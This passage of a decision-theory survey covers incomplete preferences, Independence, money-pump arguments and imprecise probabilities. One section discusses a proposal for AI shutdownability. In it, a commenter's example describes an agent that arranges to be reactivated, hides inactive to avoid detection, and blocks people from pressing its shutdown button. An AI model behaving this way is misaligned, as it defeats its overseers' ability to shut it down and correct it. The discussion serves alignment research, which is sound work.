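| 2 | (−2, 0) | (−2, 3) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 3) |
| 4 | (0, −2) | (3, −2) |

1. A fair coin toss between (2, 0) and (−2, 0) averages (0, 0), and so does one between (0, 2) and (0, −2). By Unidimensional Expectations, the agent is indifferent between each toss and the status quo.
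2. Rolling the original die gives the same chances as tossing a coin to decide which of those two tosses to play. By Independence, the agent is indifferent between the original die and the status quo.
3. Every side of the improved die has a better prize than the same side of the original. By Independence, the agent prefers the improved die to the original, and so to the status quo.
4. On the improved die, sides 1 and 4 differ only on the second score and average (3, −1), while sides 2 and 3 differ only on the first score and average (−1, 3). By Unidimensional Expectations and Independence, the agent is indifferent between the improved die and an even chance of (3, −1) and (−1, 3).
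5. The agent therefore prefers that even chance to the status quo. But it prefers neither trade to the status quo, so this violates Negative Dominance.

The proof never averages both scores at once, and it doesn't assume that a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences. The second point matters because Lederman lets the amounts of each good vary without limit, so the set of prizes is not compact and the theorem of Dubra and colleagues doesn't apply. Someone who rejects the set-of-utilities model for that reason still faces the conflict.

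### Which assumptions matter

The gaps in the example are wide because the agent has no exchange rate between its two scores. Lederman shows that the conflict remains if it has a rough one. Suppose the agent knows that a point on the first score is worth between half a point and two points on the second. It then prefers (3, −1) to the status quo, since three points on the first score are worth at least one and a half on the second. But it still has gaps between the status quo and both (3, −2) and (−2, 3), and an even chance of those two averages (0.5, 0.5). Narrowing the range changes which trades cause the conflict, but some always do.

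The proof needs two trades that each have a gap with the status quo, and a point between them that is better than the status quo. The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied preferences for which this cannot happen. Lederman thinks such preferences fit poorly with the usual reason for having gaps. If an agent can't decide whether to give up some marbles for matchsticks, it will probably also struggle to decide whether to give up some matchsticks for marbles. An agent that treats the two goods alike must have both kinds of gap.

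Risk aversion doesn't remove the conflict either. Lederman replaces Unidimensional Expectations with weaker assumptions that let the agent care less about each extra marble or dislike gambling with marbles. Roughly, they require only that a gamble over amounts of one good is as good as some fixed amount of it between the gamble's best and worst outcomes. These weaker assumptions are still incompatible with Independence and Negative Dominance when there are enough gaps.

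One way to keep both axioms is to include in the set every utility function that never assigns a lower utility to more of either good, but this makes the agent extremely cautious. One such function assigns 1 to any outcome with at least as much of both goods as the status quo and 0 to everything else, so it favours the status quo over the coin toss between the two trades. Another assigns 0 to any outcome with no more of either good than the status quo and 1 to everything else, so it favours the toss. The agent therefore has a gap between the toss and the status quo, as Negative Dominance requires. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance holds throughout this version of the model.

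But the same two functions also disagree about a bet with a 99 percent chance of gaining a hundred matchsticks and a 1 percent chance of losing one, so an agent with this set has a gap there too, even with only matchsticks at stake. In the set-of-utilities model, how many lotteries an agent ranks therefore depends on which functions are in its set. An agent with only John's and David's functions ranks the toss between the two trades, while an agent with every function that never counts more of a good as worse leaves even very favourable bets unranked.

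### A theory without Independence

Lederman also builds a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and lets Mira value marbles by their average, but gives up Independence. Under its main principle, Good Expectations, an agent that can rank all the prizes of a lottery against one another is indifferent between the lottery and its average. In the Easy Game, Mira gains four of each good on heads and loses two of each on tails. She prefers one prize to the other, so the principle applies, and she should play because the average is a gain of one of each good. In the Hard Game there is a gap between the prizes, so the principle does not apply.

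Lederman adds to Good Expectations a form of stochastic dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson defend for agents with gaps, and proves that the two together are consistent with Negative Dominance. If an agent can rank all the prizes of a lottery, the best prize is at least as good as the average and the worst is no better than the average. So when Good Expectations implies that the agent prefers one such lottery to another, the agent also prefers the best prize of the first to the worst prize of the second, which is the kind of pair Negative Dominance requires.

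The drawback is that the agent rejects steps of the proof that look harmless. In the ordering Lederman uses to show consistency, the agent is not indifferent between the original die and the status quo, even though it is indifferent between the status quo and each of the tosses that make up the die. It also isn't indifferent between the improved die and the coin toss between the two trades. Denying either indifference would be enough to block the proof, and Lederman would prefer a theory that denies only one. He leaves open whether such a theory can keep the rest of his principles.

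Lederman also has no explanation for why Independence should fail here. Economists who reject it usually appeal to choices like those Allais described, where mixing in another lottery changes how safe a gamble is. Nothing like that happens in steps 2 and 4. Most people who defend risk aversion also consider it permissible rather than compulsory, whereas his theory has to make even a risk-neutral agent violate Independence because of the gaps in its preferences. Violating Independence also carries a risk in sequential choice.

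Anyone who keeps Independence also has to explain why Mira must prefer the Hard Game although she prefers neither prize. Schoenfield accused her opponents of an expected-value fetish in Hare's case, and Lederman thinks a similar charge fits this case better, because Mira would have to care about some feature of the game as a whole. He can make sense of this if the gaps in her preferences come from indeterminacy about which complete ranking is correct. The game could then be better on every candidate ranking, even though no prize is.

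The weightings calculated earlier have this structure. That seems a good defence for an agent whose gaps reflect disagreement among complete rankings, as John and David's do. It doesn't help someone who thinks there is no correct ranking to be undecided about.

### Whether the puzzle supports completeness

An agent with complete preferences can satisfy Independence, Unidimensional Expectations and Negative Dominance together. Some readers may therefore take the puzzle as an argument that rational preferences must be complete. Lederman thinks it should make us only slightly more confident of this.

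His main reason has to do with how an agent's preferences relate to what is better. Suppose Mira knows that trading two matchsticks for four marbles is neither better for her than keeping what she has, nor worse, nor equally good. If someone tells her she must form a preference anyway, she can reasonably ask why. So the puzzle supports a requirement of complete preferences only if it also shows that betterness is complete.

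Lederman doubts that it shows this, because he thinks betterness between outcomes is more basic than betterness between gambles. He uses money as an analogy. One bundle of dollar bills is worth at least as much as another if it contains at least as many bills. It is much harder to say which of two casino gambles is worth more, and there may be no single answer, but this doesn't cast doubt on how we compare the bundles. Similarly, an untidy ranking of gambles may be weak evidence about whether the ranking of their prizes has gaps. This is plausible for betterness, but it is less helpful to an agent that still has to choose among gambles.

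Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, since retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, challenge incompleteness further. They consider two people who may each live an artist's life, a, or a banker's life, b. Neither life is better than the other, and they are not equally good. The same is true of b and a slightly better artist's life, a+. Each pair in the table lists the first person's life and then the second's, and a fair coin decides between the columns.

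| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Different careers | (a, b) | (b, a) |
| Same career | (a+, a) | (b, b) |

The second person's chances are the same under both lotteries. The first person is also equally likely to be an artist under both, but has a better life as an artist under "same career". By a principle called Personal Good, "same career" is therefore better overall. Yet no outcome of "same career" is better than any outcome of "different careers", because in every comparison at least one person swaps one career for the other. Negative Dominance then implies that "same career" is not better.

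This argument doesn't use Independence or assign numbers to lives, so adopting Lederman's theory doesn't avoid it. Tarsney and colleagues present it as a general case for completeness, but they accept that a defender of gaps can instead reject Personal Good or Negative Dominance. Egalitarians already have grounds to reject Personal Good, because it ignores whether people end up equally well off. The philosopher Ralf Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, would reject Personal Good. Tarsney and colleagues think rejecting Negative Dominance is more natural, especially for those who see incompleteness as indeterminacy between complete rankings. They also show that the two principles can conflict even without gaps when a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes, which makes it easier to doubt that both always hold.

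Their argument has less force against gaps in a single agent's preferences, because Personal Good is appealing on account of people's interests and, as Lederman points out, Mira's marbles and matchsticks don't have interests. For an agent like her, his original conflict is the stronger challenge, and rejecting Negative Dominance resolves it without filling any of the gaps in her preferences between outcomes.

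### Which gaps survive

An agent that keeps Independence and averages each of its two functions over the possible outcomes must prefer the fair coin toss to the status quo. It may still accept or refuse either trade on its own. This preference doesn't give it an exchange rate between its two scores, since the toss is better at every rate. Averaging adds only the preferences that all the weightings share.

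Averaging still leaves some lotteries unranked against the status quo. Suppose the agent gets (3, −1) nine times in ten and (−1, 3) otherwise. The expected scores are (2.6, −0.6), better than the status quo on the first function and worse on the second, so the agent has a preference gap. Adding a tenth of a point to both scores doesn't close it. A weighting ranks the lottery above the status quo if it puts more than three sixteenths of the weight on the first function, and below it if it puts less. To rank this lottery, the agent would have to settle something about the exchange rate between the two functions, which it didn't need to do for the fair coin.

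Independence also guarantees that every gap between outcomes reappears among lotteries. If the agent has a gap between (3, −1) and the status quo, it must also have one between any two lotteries made by mixing each with the same third option in the same proportion. For example, mixing each half and half with (−1, 3) gives (1, 1) and (−0.5, 1.5), and the agent prefers neither. So the axiom that requires the agent to prefer the coin toss to the status quo also prevents it from ranking all lotteries while any gap between outcomes remains.

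## Money pumps that run through chance events

Lederman gives up Independence so that an agent need not prefer a gamble when it prefers none of the gamble's prizes. An agent that follows him keeps its preferential gaps and leaves more lotteries unranked than it would under the set-of-utilities model. But a standard defence of Independence is that an agent that violates it will sometimes pay for something it could have kept for free.

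### The pump against violations of Independence

*Money-Pump Arguments* gives this defence in its simplest form. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to a mixture of X and Z in the same proportion. The agent holds a ticket that yields Y if some event E happens and Z if it doesn't.

1. At the first node, the agent can pay a small fee and leave. It then gets Y− if E happens and Z− if it doesn't, which are slightly worse than Y and Z.
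2. If it refuses to pay, it waits to see whether E happens. If E doesn't happen, it gets Z.
3. If E happens, it can keep Y or swap it for X.

At the last node the agent prefers X to Y, so it will swap Y for X. If it refuses to pay the fee, it will therefore get X if E happens and Z otherwise. The agent prefers its original ticket to that mixture, and if the fee is small enough it also prefers the ticket with the fee deducted. It therefore pays the fee and ends up with Y− or Z−, although it would have had Y or Z if it had refused every offer.

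Gustafsson builds a similar pump for the choices that Allais described. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people would rather have a 10 percent chance of $5 million than an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss gives such a person the 11 percent chance on heads and the three-part gamble on tails. Either way, they would pay, say, $2 to swap it for the option they prefer to it. But before the toss, the overall chances are the same whether they plan to swap in both cases or in neither. They have a 5 percent chance of $5 million, a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing. Someone who foresees paying $2 for no benefit will pay $1 before the toss to avoid the later offer, even though they could have refused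 every offer and paid nothing.

Neither pump assumes complete or transitive preferences, so both work on an agent with gaps in its preferences if those preferences also reverse in one of these ways.

### Where the argument needs Completeness

An agent can also violate Independence without reversing a preference. The table lists the possible violations and what Gustafsson uses to exclude each one.

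| Between X and Y | Between their mixtures with Z | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers X | Prefers the mixture with Y | The pump alone |
| Prefers X | Indifferent | The pump, Transitivity and stochastic dominance |
| Prefers X | Gap | Completeness |
| Indifferent | Prefers one | The pump, Transitivity and stochastic dominance |
| Indifferent | Gap | Completeness |
| Gap | Prefers one, or indifferent | Completeness |

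In the second row, Gustafsson first makes X slightly worse, giving X−. The agent still prefers X− to Y, but by stochastic dominance it prefers the mixture with X to the mixture with X−. It is indifferent between the mixture with X and the mixture with Y, so by Transitivity it prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X−. This is the reversal in the first row, so the same pump applies. The fourth row works in much the same way.

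Both arguments need Transitivity, and Gustafsson's defence of Transitivity in the book assumes Completeness. He had argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) that the usual money pump for Transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences. So the arguments in the second and fourth rows are a problem for an agent with incomplete preferences only if its preferences are transitive anyway, as they are in the set-of-utilities model.

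The pump adds no independent argument in the three rows that contain a gap. Lederman's Easy Game is an even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2), which averages (1, 1). A cautious agent prefers this game to nothing. But suppose it has a gap between two mixtures, one an even chance of the game or (3, −3), the other an even chance of nothing or (3, −3). Good Expectations doesn't settle this comparison, because the agent can't rank (3, −3) against (−2, −2). Suppose the agent holds the second mixture as a ticket that gives nothing on heads and (3, −3) on tails. It can give up a tenth of a point on each score to leave, or it can wait for the toss and play the Easy Game if the coin lands heads.

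The agent foresees that it will play the game if the coin lands heads. If it compares only that plan with paying, it may have a preferential gap between the two and pay. But it could also refuse to pay and then decline the game, which is better than paying whichever way the coin lands. An agent that compares all its plans therefore won't pay. It waits, plays if the coin lands heads, and never has to act against a preference.

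This holds more generally for any agent whose preferences and indifferences are all ones that the set-of-utilities model would give it, so that it differs from the model only in having more gaps. Such an agent can never be in a row without a gap, because the model satisfies Independence. It also always has a safe plan, provided that the probabilities don't depend on what it plans. Any plan that is undominated in the model is undominated for the agent too, since the agent has no preferences that the model lacks. In the model, an undominated plan has undominated continuations after every possible event, so the agent will never prefer to abandon it. The agent must still choose its plan carefully, because some plans that look acceptable at the start, such as declining the Easy Game on heads, contain steps it would later reject.

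### The argument for Completeness

Gustafsson needs his separate argument for Completeness to exclude the rows with gaps, and that argument involves no chance events. Its main pump is the series of four choices in which a cautious agent stops at once with A−, although it could have had A for free. The agent stops because it follows a precaution principle, which Gustafsson derives from a smaller tree. In that tree, the agent can stop with A or go on to choose between A− and B, where it has a gap.

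1. An agent that goes on and takes A− has acted irrationally over the sequence as a whole, because it could have had A.
2. If its beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the choices in an irrational sequence must be irrational.
3. The second choice can't be the irrational one. A is no longer available by then, and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−.
4. So if the agent takes A−, its mistake was to go on.
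5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent in fact does afterwards. So going on is a mistake even if the agent would have taken B.

Under the resulting narrow principle, an agent should take an option now if continuing would lead to a choice between a worse version of that option and something the agent doesn't prefer to the worse version. Gustafsson also defends a broader rule, precautionary backward induction, though he thinks the case for it is slightly less conclusive. Under this rule, an agent should avoid an option that could turn out worse than its alternative and could not turn out better, counting only outcomes the agent could reach without choosing irrationally.

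Rabinowicz challenges step 2. Suppose an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one that runs B, A, A− from best to worst and one that runs A, A−, B. Swapping A for B is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is an improvement on the second. Making both swaps leaves the agent with A−, which is worse than A on both rankings, yet neither swap alone seems irrational. Gustafsson replies that a rule against the sequence could not steer the agent away from it if no single choice violated the rule, because the agent can make only one choice at a time.

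Caution doesn't help in another tree, which Gustafsson credits to Hammond. One first move leads to a choice between A− and B, and the other to a choice between A and B−. Whichever move the agent makes, it may end up with a worse version of something it could have had. Gustafsson doesn't think this would make a good exploitation scheme, because the agent may also end up with A or B and lose nothing, so he builds the longer pump.

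### Making the harmless choice later

An agent can handle all of this the same way it escapes the four-choice pump, by going on and then making the harmless choice. In the small tree it can take B, and in Hammond's tree it can take B after one first move and A after the other. Because it can decline to make the bad choice, it doesn't need to pay for protection against it.

Gustafsson's derivation makes no assumption about what the agent expects to do, so it applies even to an agent that is certain it will choose well. That makes the principle far more cautious than the agent's own preferences over lotteries. At the third node of the four-choice pump, the agent can stop with B or go on to a choice between A and B−. Let B− be (0.9, 2.9), and let q be the chance that the agent would take it. Going on is then worth

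(1 − q) × (2, 1) + q × (0.9, 2.9) = (2 − 1.1q, 1 + 1.9q)

while B is worth (1, 3). In the set-of-utilities model, the agent prefers to stop only if q is at least 10/11, or about 91 percent. Below that it has a gap. The precaution principle makes it stop even when q is zero. It would be sensible to avoid a small risk of B− if the agent were indifferent between A and B, because the risk would then break a tie. But there is no tie to break when the agent has a gap between them.

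Gustafsson considers an agent that sticks to its plan unless it prefers to do something else. He grants that the pump would fail if rationality required agents to do this, but he rejects the requirement because it conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability. Even if he is right to reject it, the agent isn't exploitable, because it can avoid the loss as long as it is disposed to keep its plan and knows that it is.

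### Elga's two bets

So far the agent has known the odds. An agent with imprecise probabilities gives a claim a range of probabilities rather than a single best estimate. Petersen sets such agents aside, but their preferences are incomplete in the same way. The best-known argument against them, from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), also concerns a missed gain. Elga argues that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities.

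In one example, an agent is offered two bets on the same claim, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming, and it learns nothing relevant between them. Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5.

Suppose the agent's probability for the claim ranges from 10 to 80 percent. The table gives the expected winnings in dollars at each end of the range.

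| Plan | At 10 percent | At 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first bet | 12.5 | −5 |
| Accept only the second bet | −7.5 | 10 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 |

The two ends of the range play the same role here as John's and David's utility functions. Taken alone, each bet is better than nothing at one end of the range and worse at the other, so the agent may refuse it. If it refuses both, it gives up a guaranteed $5. An agent with an exact probability never refuses both, because the first bet is worth taking if the probability is below 60 percent and the second if it is above 40 percent, and at least one of these is always true.

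An agent with imprecise probabilities can avoid the loss by treating the pair of offers as a single decision problem. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both at every probability in the range, so the agent rules out refusing both. It may still accept either bet alone or both. If it doesn't know the second bet is coming, it may refuse each bet as it arrives, but then it has never knowingly turned down a sure gain.

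The difficulty arises because the agent settles the first bet before it faces the second. Once it has refused the first, it has to accept the second, even though it has a preferential gap between the second bet and no bet. Someone with the same beliefs and money who was offered only the second bet could refuse it. This is the same dispute over Decision-Tree Separability, and Petersen's rule DSM handles it as before.

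Seamus Bradley and Steele (2014) also reject Elga's conclusion in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*. They agree that the test is whether an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, but argue that such an agent can and that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. A second reply, *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, defends imprecise models against Elga. It points out that these models became popular because exact probabilities represent agnosticism badly, a reason to keep them that is unrelated to betting.

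### Agents that care about ambiguity

Someone betting on the colour of a ball may prefer to draw from an urn that is half red and half black rather than one whose contents are unknown, whichever colour the bet is on. This is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from having a gap because the agent definitely prefers one of the bets. Daniel Ellsberg, who made such cases famous in 1961, denied that this behaviour amounts to "throwing away utility". *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that ambiguity aversion can't be money-pumped. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that it can.

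Call the claim with clearer evidence H and the more ambiguous one U. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a bet on H to a bet on U, and also prefers a bet against H to a bet against U. For an ambiguity-seeking agent, the roles of the two claims are reversed. Elga and Gustafsson assume that:

- the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and remain so when it learns something;
- its preferences over outcomes don't change;
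- once it learns something, it compares bets only by what they pay in the states that are still possible;
- if it prefers one bet to another, it would still prefer the first after some small deduction.

They don't assume Independence or the Sure-Thing Principle, which many defenders of ambiguity aversion reject.

The proof depends on telling the agent whether H and U have the same truth value. If they do, a bet on H pays exactly what a bet on U pays, so the agent is indifferent between those bets, and also between the bets against H and U. If they don't, a bet on U pays the same as a bet against H, and a bet on H pays the same as a bet against U. By Completeness, the agent then either prefers the bet on U to the bet on H or finds the bet on H at least as good.

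- If it prefers the bet on U, its original preference for betting on H has gone, whichever news it received.
- If it finds the bet on H at least as good, then the bet against U is at least as good as the bet against H. Its original preference for betting against H has gone, again whichever news it received.

So the agent always has a preference that it knows it will lose, and this can cost it money. Suppose it values a ticket on red from the known urn at $5 more than one on red from the unknown urn. It holds the known-urn ticket, with a $1 charge attached. It can pay another dollar to leave with that ticket, or it can learn whether the two balls match in colour and then choose whether to swap for the unknown-urn ticket, which has no charge. Suppose also that, whatever it learned, it would then find the tickets equally good apart from the charge, and so would swap. At the start, it prefers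 the known-urn ticket with $2 deducted to the unknown-urn ticket, so it pays the extra dollar to avoid swapping later. It could have kept its original ticket without paying that dollar by refusing every offer.

The agent in this example predicts its own choices. Elga and Gustafsson also build a pump for agents that make plans without asking whether they will keep them, and for agents that look only at the next trade. They acknowledge that to prove these agents irrational, one would also have to show that suitable alternative preferences escape money pumps and answer general objections to treating exploitability as irrational.

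Their result doesn't cover agents with gaps, which they leave to Gustafsson's arguments for Completeness, including a new, unpublished one. The proof fails for such agents at the step where the balls don't match, because the agent may then have a gap between the bet on H and the bet on U. An agent that has gaps but no attitude to ambiguity doesn't even meet the starting condition. If it prefers one bet to another only when the first is better at every probability in its range, it can't prefer both the bet on H and the bet against H. The first preference requires H to be more likely than U at every probability, and the second requires it to be less likely.

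An agent with imprecise probabilities can still lose a preference when it gets the same kind of news. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and it can swap the ticket for $45. At first it prefers the ticket, because the ticket is worth $50. Then it learns whether the coin result matches the truth of an unrelated claim (heads for true, tails for false), to which it gives a probability between 10 and 80 percent. If they match, its probability for heads now covers the same range, so the ticket is worth between $10 and $80. If they don't match, the ticket is worth between $20 and $90. In both cases the agent now has a preferential gap between the ticket and $45. Philosophers call it "dilation" when a probability spreads out like this.

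If the agent would swap after either piece of news, its plan is worth $45 when it could have had one worth $50. But swapping only if they match, or only if they don't, is acceptable. The agent therefore has to decide in advance when it will swap and remember its decision. It never has to go against a preference to keep to that decision, because it has a preferential gap between the two options whichever news it receives.

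### Planning and resolve

In every pump in this section, the agent can follow a plan that avoids the loss. The pumps differ in whether the agent will still be willing to carry out that plan when the time comes.

| Pump | Plan that avoids the loss | Does the agent have to choose against a preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Gustafsson's pump for Completeness | Go on, and end with A or B | No |
| Elga's two bets | Accept at least one | No |
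| Dilation | Keep the ticket after at least one piece of news | No |
| Independence, with a gap between the mixtures | Refuse the fee, then swap Y for X | No |
| Independence, with a reversed preference | Refuse the fee, then keep Y | Yes |
| Allais's choices | Refuse every swap | Yes |
| Ambiguity aversion | Learn the news, then keep the original ticket | Yes |

In the first four cases, an agent can avoid exploitation by comparing whole plans and sticking to the one it chose. If it doesn't rank the options at a later node, its plan can determine which one it picks. An agent can therefore drop Independence without becoming exploitable if it does so by leaving lotteries unranked.

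In the last three cases, the agent will prefer to do something else by the time it has to act. DSM never makes an agent choose against a current preference, so it can't help. Only a fully resolute agent avoids the loss, and Gustafsson has a stronger objection to this agent than to one that keeps its plan when it lacks a preference between its options. If the description of each outcome includes everything the agent cares about, then an agent that acts against its preference gives up something it cares about to follow a plan that no longer serves its ends. It could instead change its preferences to fit the plan, but Gustafsson would take that as a sign that the original preferences were irrational. Petersen's results don't protect these agents either, because he assumes that an agent values a plan by averaging over chance events, and such an agent never has the reversed preferences these pumps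 exploit.

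## Whether following an undominated plan amounts to having complete preferences

An agent that compares whole plans and sticks to the one it chose can avoid the losses that its preferential gaps might cause. But an observer would see it settle each comparison as it came up, much as an agent without gaps would. This raises the question of what difference the gaps still make.

### Permissible, mandatory and chosen

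Petersen and Eric Chen, who co-wrote the part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* on this question, start from Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they make mandatory, and the choice the agent actually makes. If an agent is indifferent between two options, both are permissible and neither is mandatory, though it ends up choosing one. Petersen and Chen say the same about two options with a gap between them. For the gap to remain, both options must have been permissible before the agent chose, and which one it took doesn't matter.

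They illustrate this with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, and from then on it behaves just like a mule that prefers hay. Petersen and Chen don't find this worrying, because the mule was meant to pick arbitrarily and is now carrying out its choice.

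The mule may face another choice when it arrives. Petersen and Chen treat this as a continuation of the same decision tree, with chance nodes for anything the agent was unsure about. A plan covers every contingency in the tree, so the agent had already settled what it would do at the new choice when it picked its plan. By Petersen's propositions, a plan that is permissible at one node is still permissible at the next. Any trammelling must therefore have been "baked into the initial choice of plans". (This doesn't apply to choices the agent never considered, for which Petersen proves separate bounds.)

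This conclusion follows almost directly from the propositions if we accept Petersen's definition of trammelling. That definition is the argument's weak point, and Wentworth objected to it.

### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth doubts that the difference between a mandatory choice and an actual one matters for shutdown. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he objects that the trammelling all happens at time zero, and he supports this with an analogy. Someone could admit that an agent's preferences over outcomes would become complete over time, but deny that this was trammelling because nobody could know in advance which completion the agent would reach. Wentworth thinks this would only redefine "trammelling", and that Petersen and Chen do the same with plans.

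Petersen replied that choosing a plan does not reveal a ranking, and that an observer can learn very little from a single choice. What an agent chooses under uncertainty depends on both its beliefs and its preferences, so different combinations of the two can explain the same choice.

Wentworth then asked what an agent's behaviour could reveal about its preferences. For shutdown, he wants an agent that turns down offers to get the button pressed, or to keep it from being pressed, when accepting would mean giving something up. The agent should still care about what happens in each case. If it turns down enough different offers of both kinds, no complete ranking can explain its behaviour, which shows that it has kept a gap in its preferences. His main question was whether a capable agent following DSM could keep behaving this way in a rich environment. Petersen thought his own results gave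 some reason for optimism, but he hadn't yet worked out how DSM would combine with the rest of Thornley's proposal.

Wentworth also conjectured that if John and David would sign a contract that made the pair act as though its preferences were more complete, then a single agent with the same preferences would commit itself to acting that way, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen answered that an agent following DSM could gain nothing from such a commitment, since no other available plan is better by the agent's own standards. Another commenter, dxu, suggested that the agent might have nothing to gain because it was already doing what the contract would have made it do.

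### Crossing a gap and coming back

In dxu's example, an agent starts with its shutdown button unpressed. It can pass through states where the button is pressed and reach an unpressed state that it prefers to the first. For instance, it might arrange to be switched on again later, then lie inactive for a while to avoid detection. If it refuses to enter the pressed states, it gives up a guaranteed gain, but if it enters them, dxu argued, it behaves like a group of subagents that have made a deal.

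Petersen asked for a version with plain options, and dxu gave what is essentially the single-sweetening money pump. An agent that foresees both offers has to swap A for B, even though it has no preference between them and could have kept A if there were no prospect of A+. Petersen replied that the agent may still end with either A+ or B, so it has no reason to shift probability from one to the other.

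The first swap is mandatory, as dxu said, but in making it the agent chooses a position from which it can have either B or A+, rather than choosing B over A. All five completions of its preferences require the swap, because A isn't the best of the three outcomes on any of them. The swap therefore follows from the agent's existing preference for A+ over A and doesn't show that its preferences have become more complete.

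But dxu raised a further worry that is harder to answer. Suppose the agent uses its starting point to break ties, so that it crosses a gap only to reach a better version of what it has. If it starts with A, it ends with A+, and if it starts with B, it keeps B. If such an agent started with its button unpressed, it would do whatever led to the best unpressed outcome, including stopping people from pressing the button. DSM permits this way of breaking ties, so a gap between pressed and unpressed outcomes doesn't guarantee that an agent won't interfere with the button.

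### Undominated plans and weighted sums

Much of this dispute turns on a mathematical result. Suppose an agent has finitely many definite plans and finitely many utility functions, U₁ to Uₙ. It can also randomise, following each plan with whatever probability it likes, and it values each mixture of plans by its expected utility on every function. Then a plan is undominated if and only if there are weights w₁ to wₙ, all greater than zero, for which it maximises

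w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

among all the available plans and mixtures.

If a plan maximises such a sum, no plan dominates it, because a dominating plan would be at least as good on every function and better on at least one, and so would have a higher sum.

The other direction is easiest to see with two functions. We can plot each plan as a point, with its score on the first function on the horizontal axis and its score on the second on the vertical axis. Mixing two plans gives the points on the line segment between them, so the mixtures of all the plans fill a polygon. The undominated plans lie on its upper right boundary, which consists of corners and straight edges that slope down to the right. We can draw a downward-sloping line through any point on this boundary so that the whole polygon lies on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. *Proof of fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong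 post, also uses a dividing surface of this kind to find weights.

With more functions, a dividing surface always exists, but some of its weights might be zero. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell dealt with most of this difficulty in 1953. They proved that in any closed convex set, each undominated point is the limit of a sequence of points that maximise sums with positive weights. Peleg (1972), in *Topological properties of the efficient point set*, gave a new proof. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, show how the finite case follows:

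1. The mixtures of finitely many plans form a solid with finitely many flat faces, counting edges and corners as faces too.
2. For any choice of weights, the plans that maximise the weighted sum make up one whole face.
3. The plans that maximise some sum with positive weights therefore make up a finite collection of faces. Each face includes its own boundary, so the collection contains all its limit points.
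4. By the 1953 theorem, every undominated plan is such a limit point, so it belongs to the collection.

The argument requires the set of available plans to have flat faces. If the plans filled a disc of radius one around the origin, (1, 0) would be undominated, but it would be best only under weights that ignore the second function. Che and colleagues prove more generally that an agent could reach any undominated point in a closed convex set by maximising one weighted sum, then maximising a second to choose among the ties, and so on, with positive weights on every function in the last round. An agent with complete preferences could go through the same rounds, so even an infinite menu contains no undominated plan that only an agent with incomplete preferences would follow.

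Research on imprecise probabilities leads to the same result. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare Maximality with Levi's rule, which they call E-admissibility and apply to a set of probability functions. They credit Peter Walley with showing that the two rules agree if the set is convex and closed and the agent can mix its options. They extend this to open sets when the options are mixtures of finitely many acts. If we read their states as utility functions and their probabilities as weights, this extension is the weighted-sum result, because the set of strictly positive weights is open.

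They also give an example, with three acts and a set of probability functions that is neither open nor closed, where the rules give different results even though the agent can mix its options. One act isn't ruled out by comparison with any other act or mixture, yet it isn't best on any function in the set. This can't happen to John and David, since any positive weighting of their two functions is allowed, but it could matter for an agent that has ruled out some exchange rates in an irregular way.

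### What a coin toss removes

This result depends on the agent being able to randomise. In one of Schervish and colleagues' examples, the first option is worth 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, the second is worth 1 if the event doesn't happen and 0 otherwise, and the third is worth 0.4 either way. We can treat these values as scores on two utility functions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The agent has a preferential gap between each pair, so Maximality permits all three.

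The third option is not the best under any weighting of the two functions. If the first function has weight w and the second 1 − w, the options are worth w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so the third option is always worth less than one of the others. An agent that compares only definite options can therefore choose an undominated option that is not the best under any weighting.

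*Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* adds a fair coin to this example. Tossing it to choose between the first two options is worth (0.5, 0.5), so the third is now dominated. A biased coin also works if it gives the first option a chance between 40 and 60 percent. If the third option were (0.6, 0.6) instead, no coin toss would dominate it, and it would be the best option for any w from 0.4 to 0.6.

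An agent that picks (0.4, 0.4) without a coin hasn't shown that it has a gap in its preferences. It could be using a rule that Schervish and colleagues discuss, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the agent's range of probabilities. With probabilities from 25 to 75 percent, the rule gives (0.4, 0.4) a value of 0.4 and the other options 0.25. This ranking is complete, though it violates Independence. An agent that shares Lederman's doubts about averaging might keep (0.4, 0.4) even if it has a coin, because it prefers neither of the coin's prizes to what it has. The weighted-sum result therefore covers agents that both average and randomise. Petersen's agents average, and a capable agent can usually find something to use as a coin.

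### Three plans and one ranking at a time

In the two-branch tree with the fair coin, refusing both swaps is dominated, which leaves three plans.

| Plan | Value | Weights on the first function that make it best | Completion that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only B for A | (1, 3) | One third or less | B on top |
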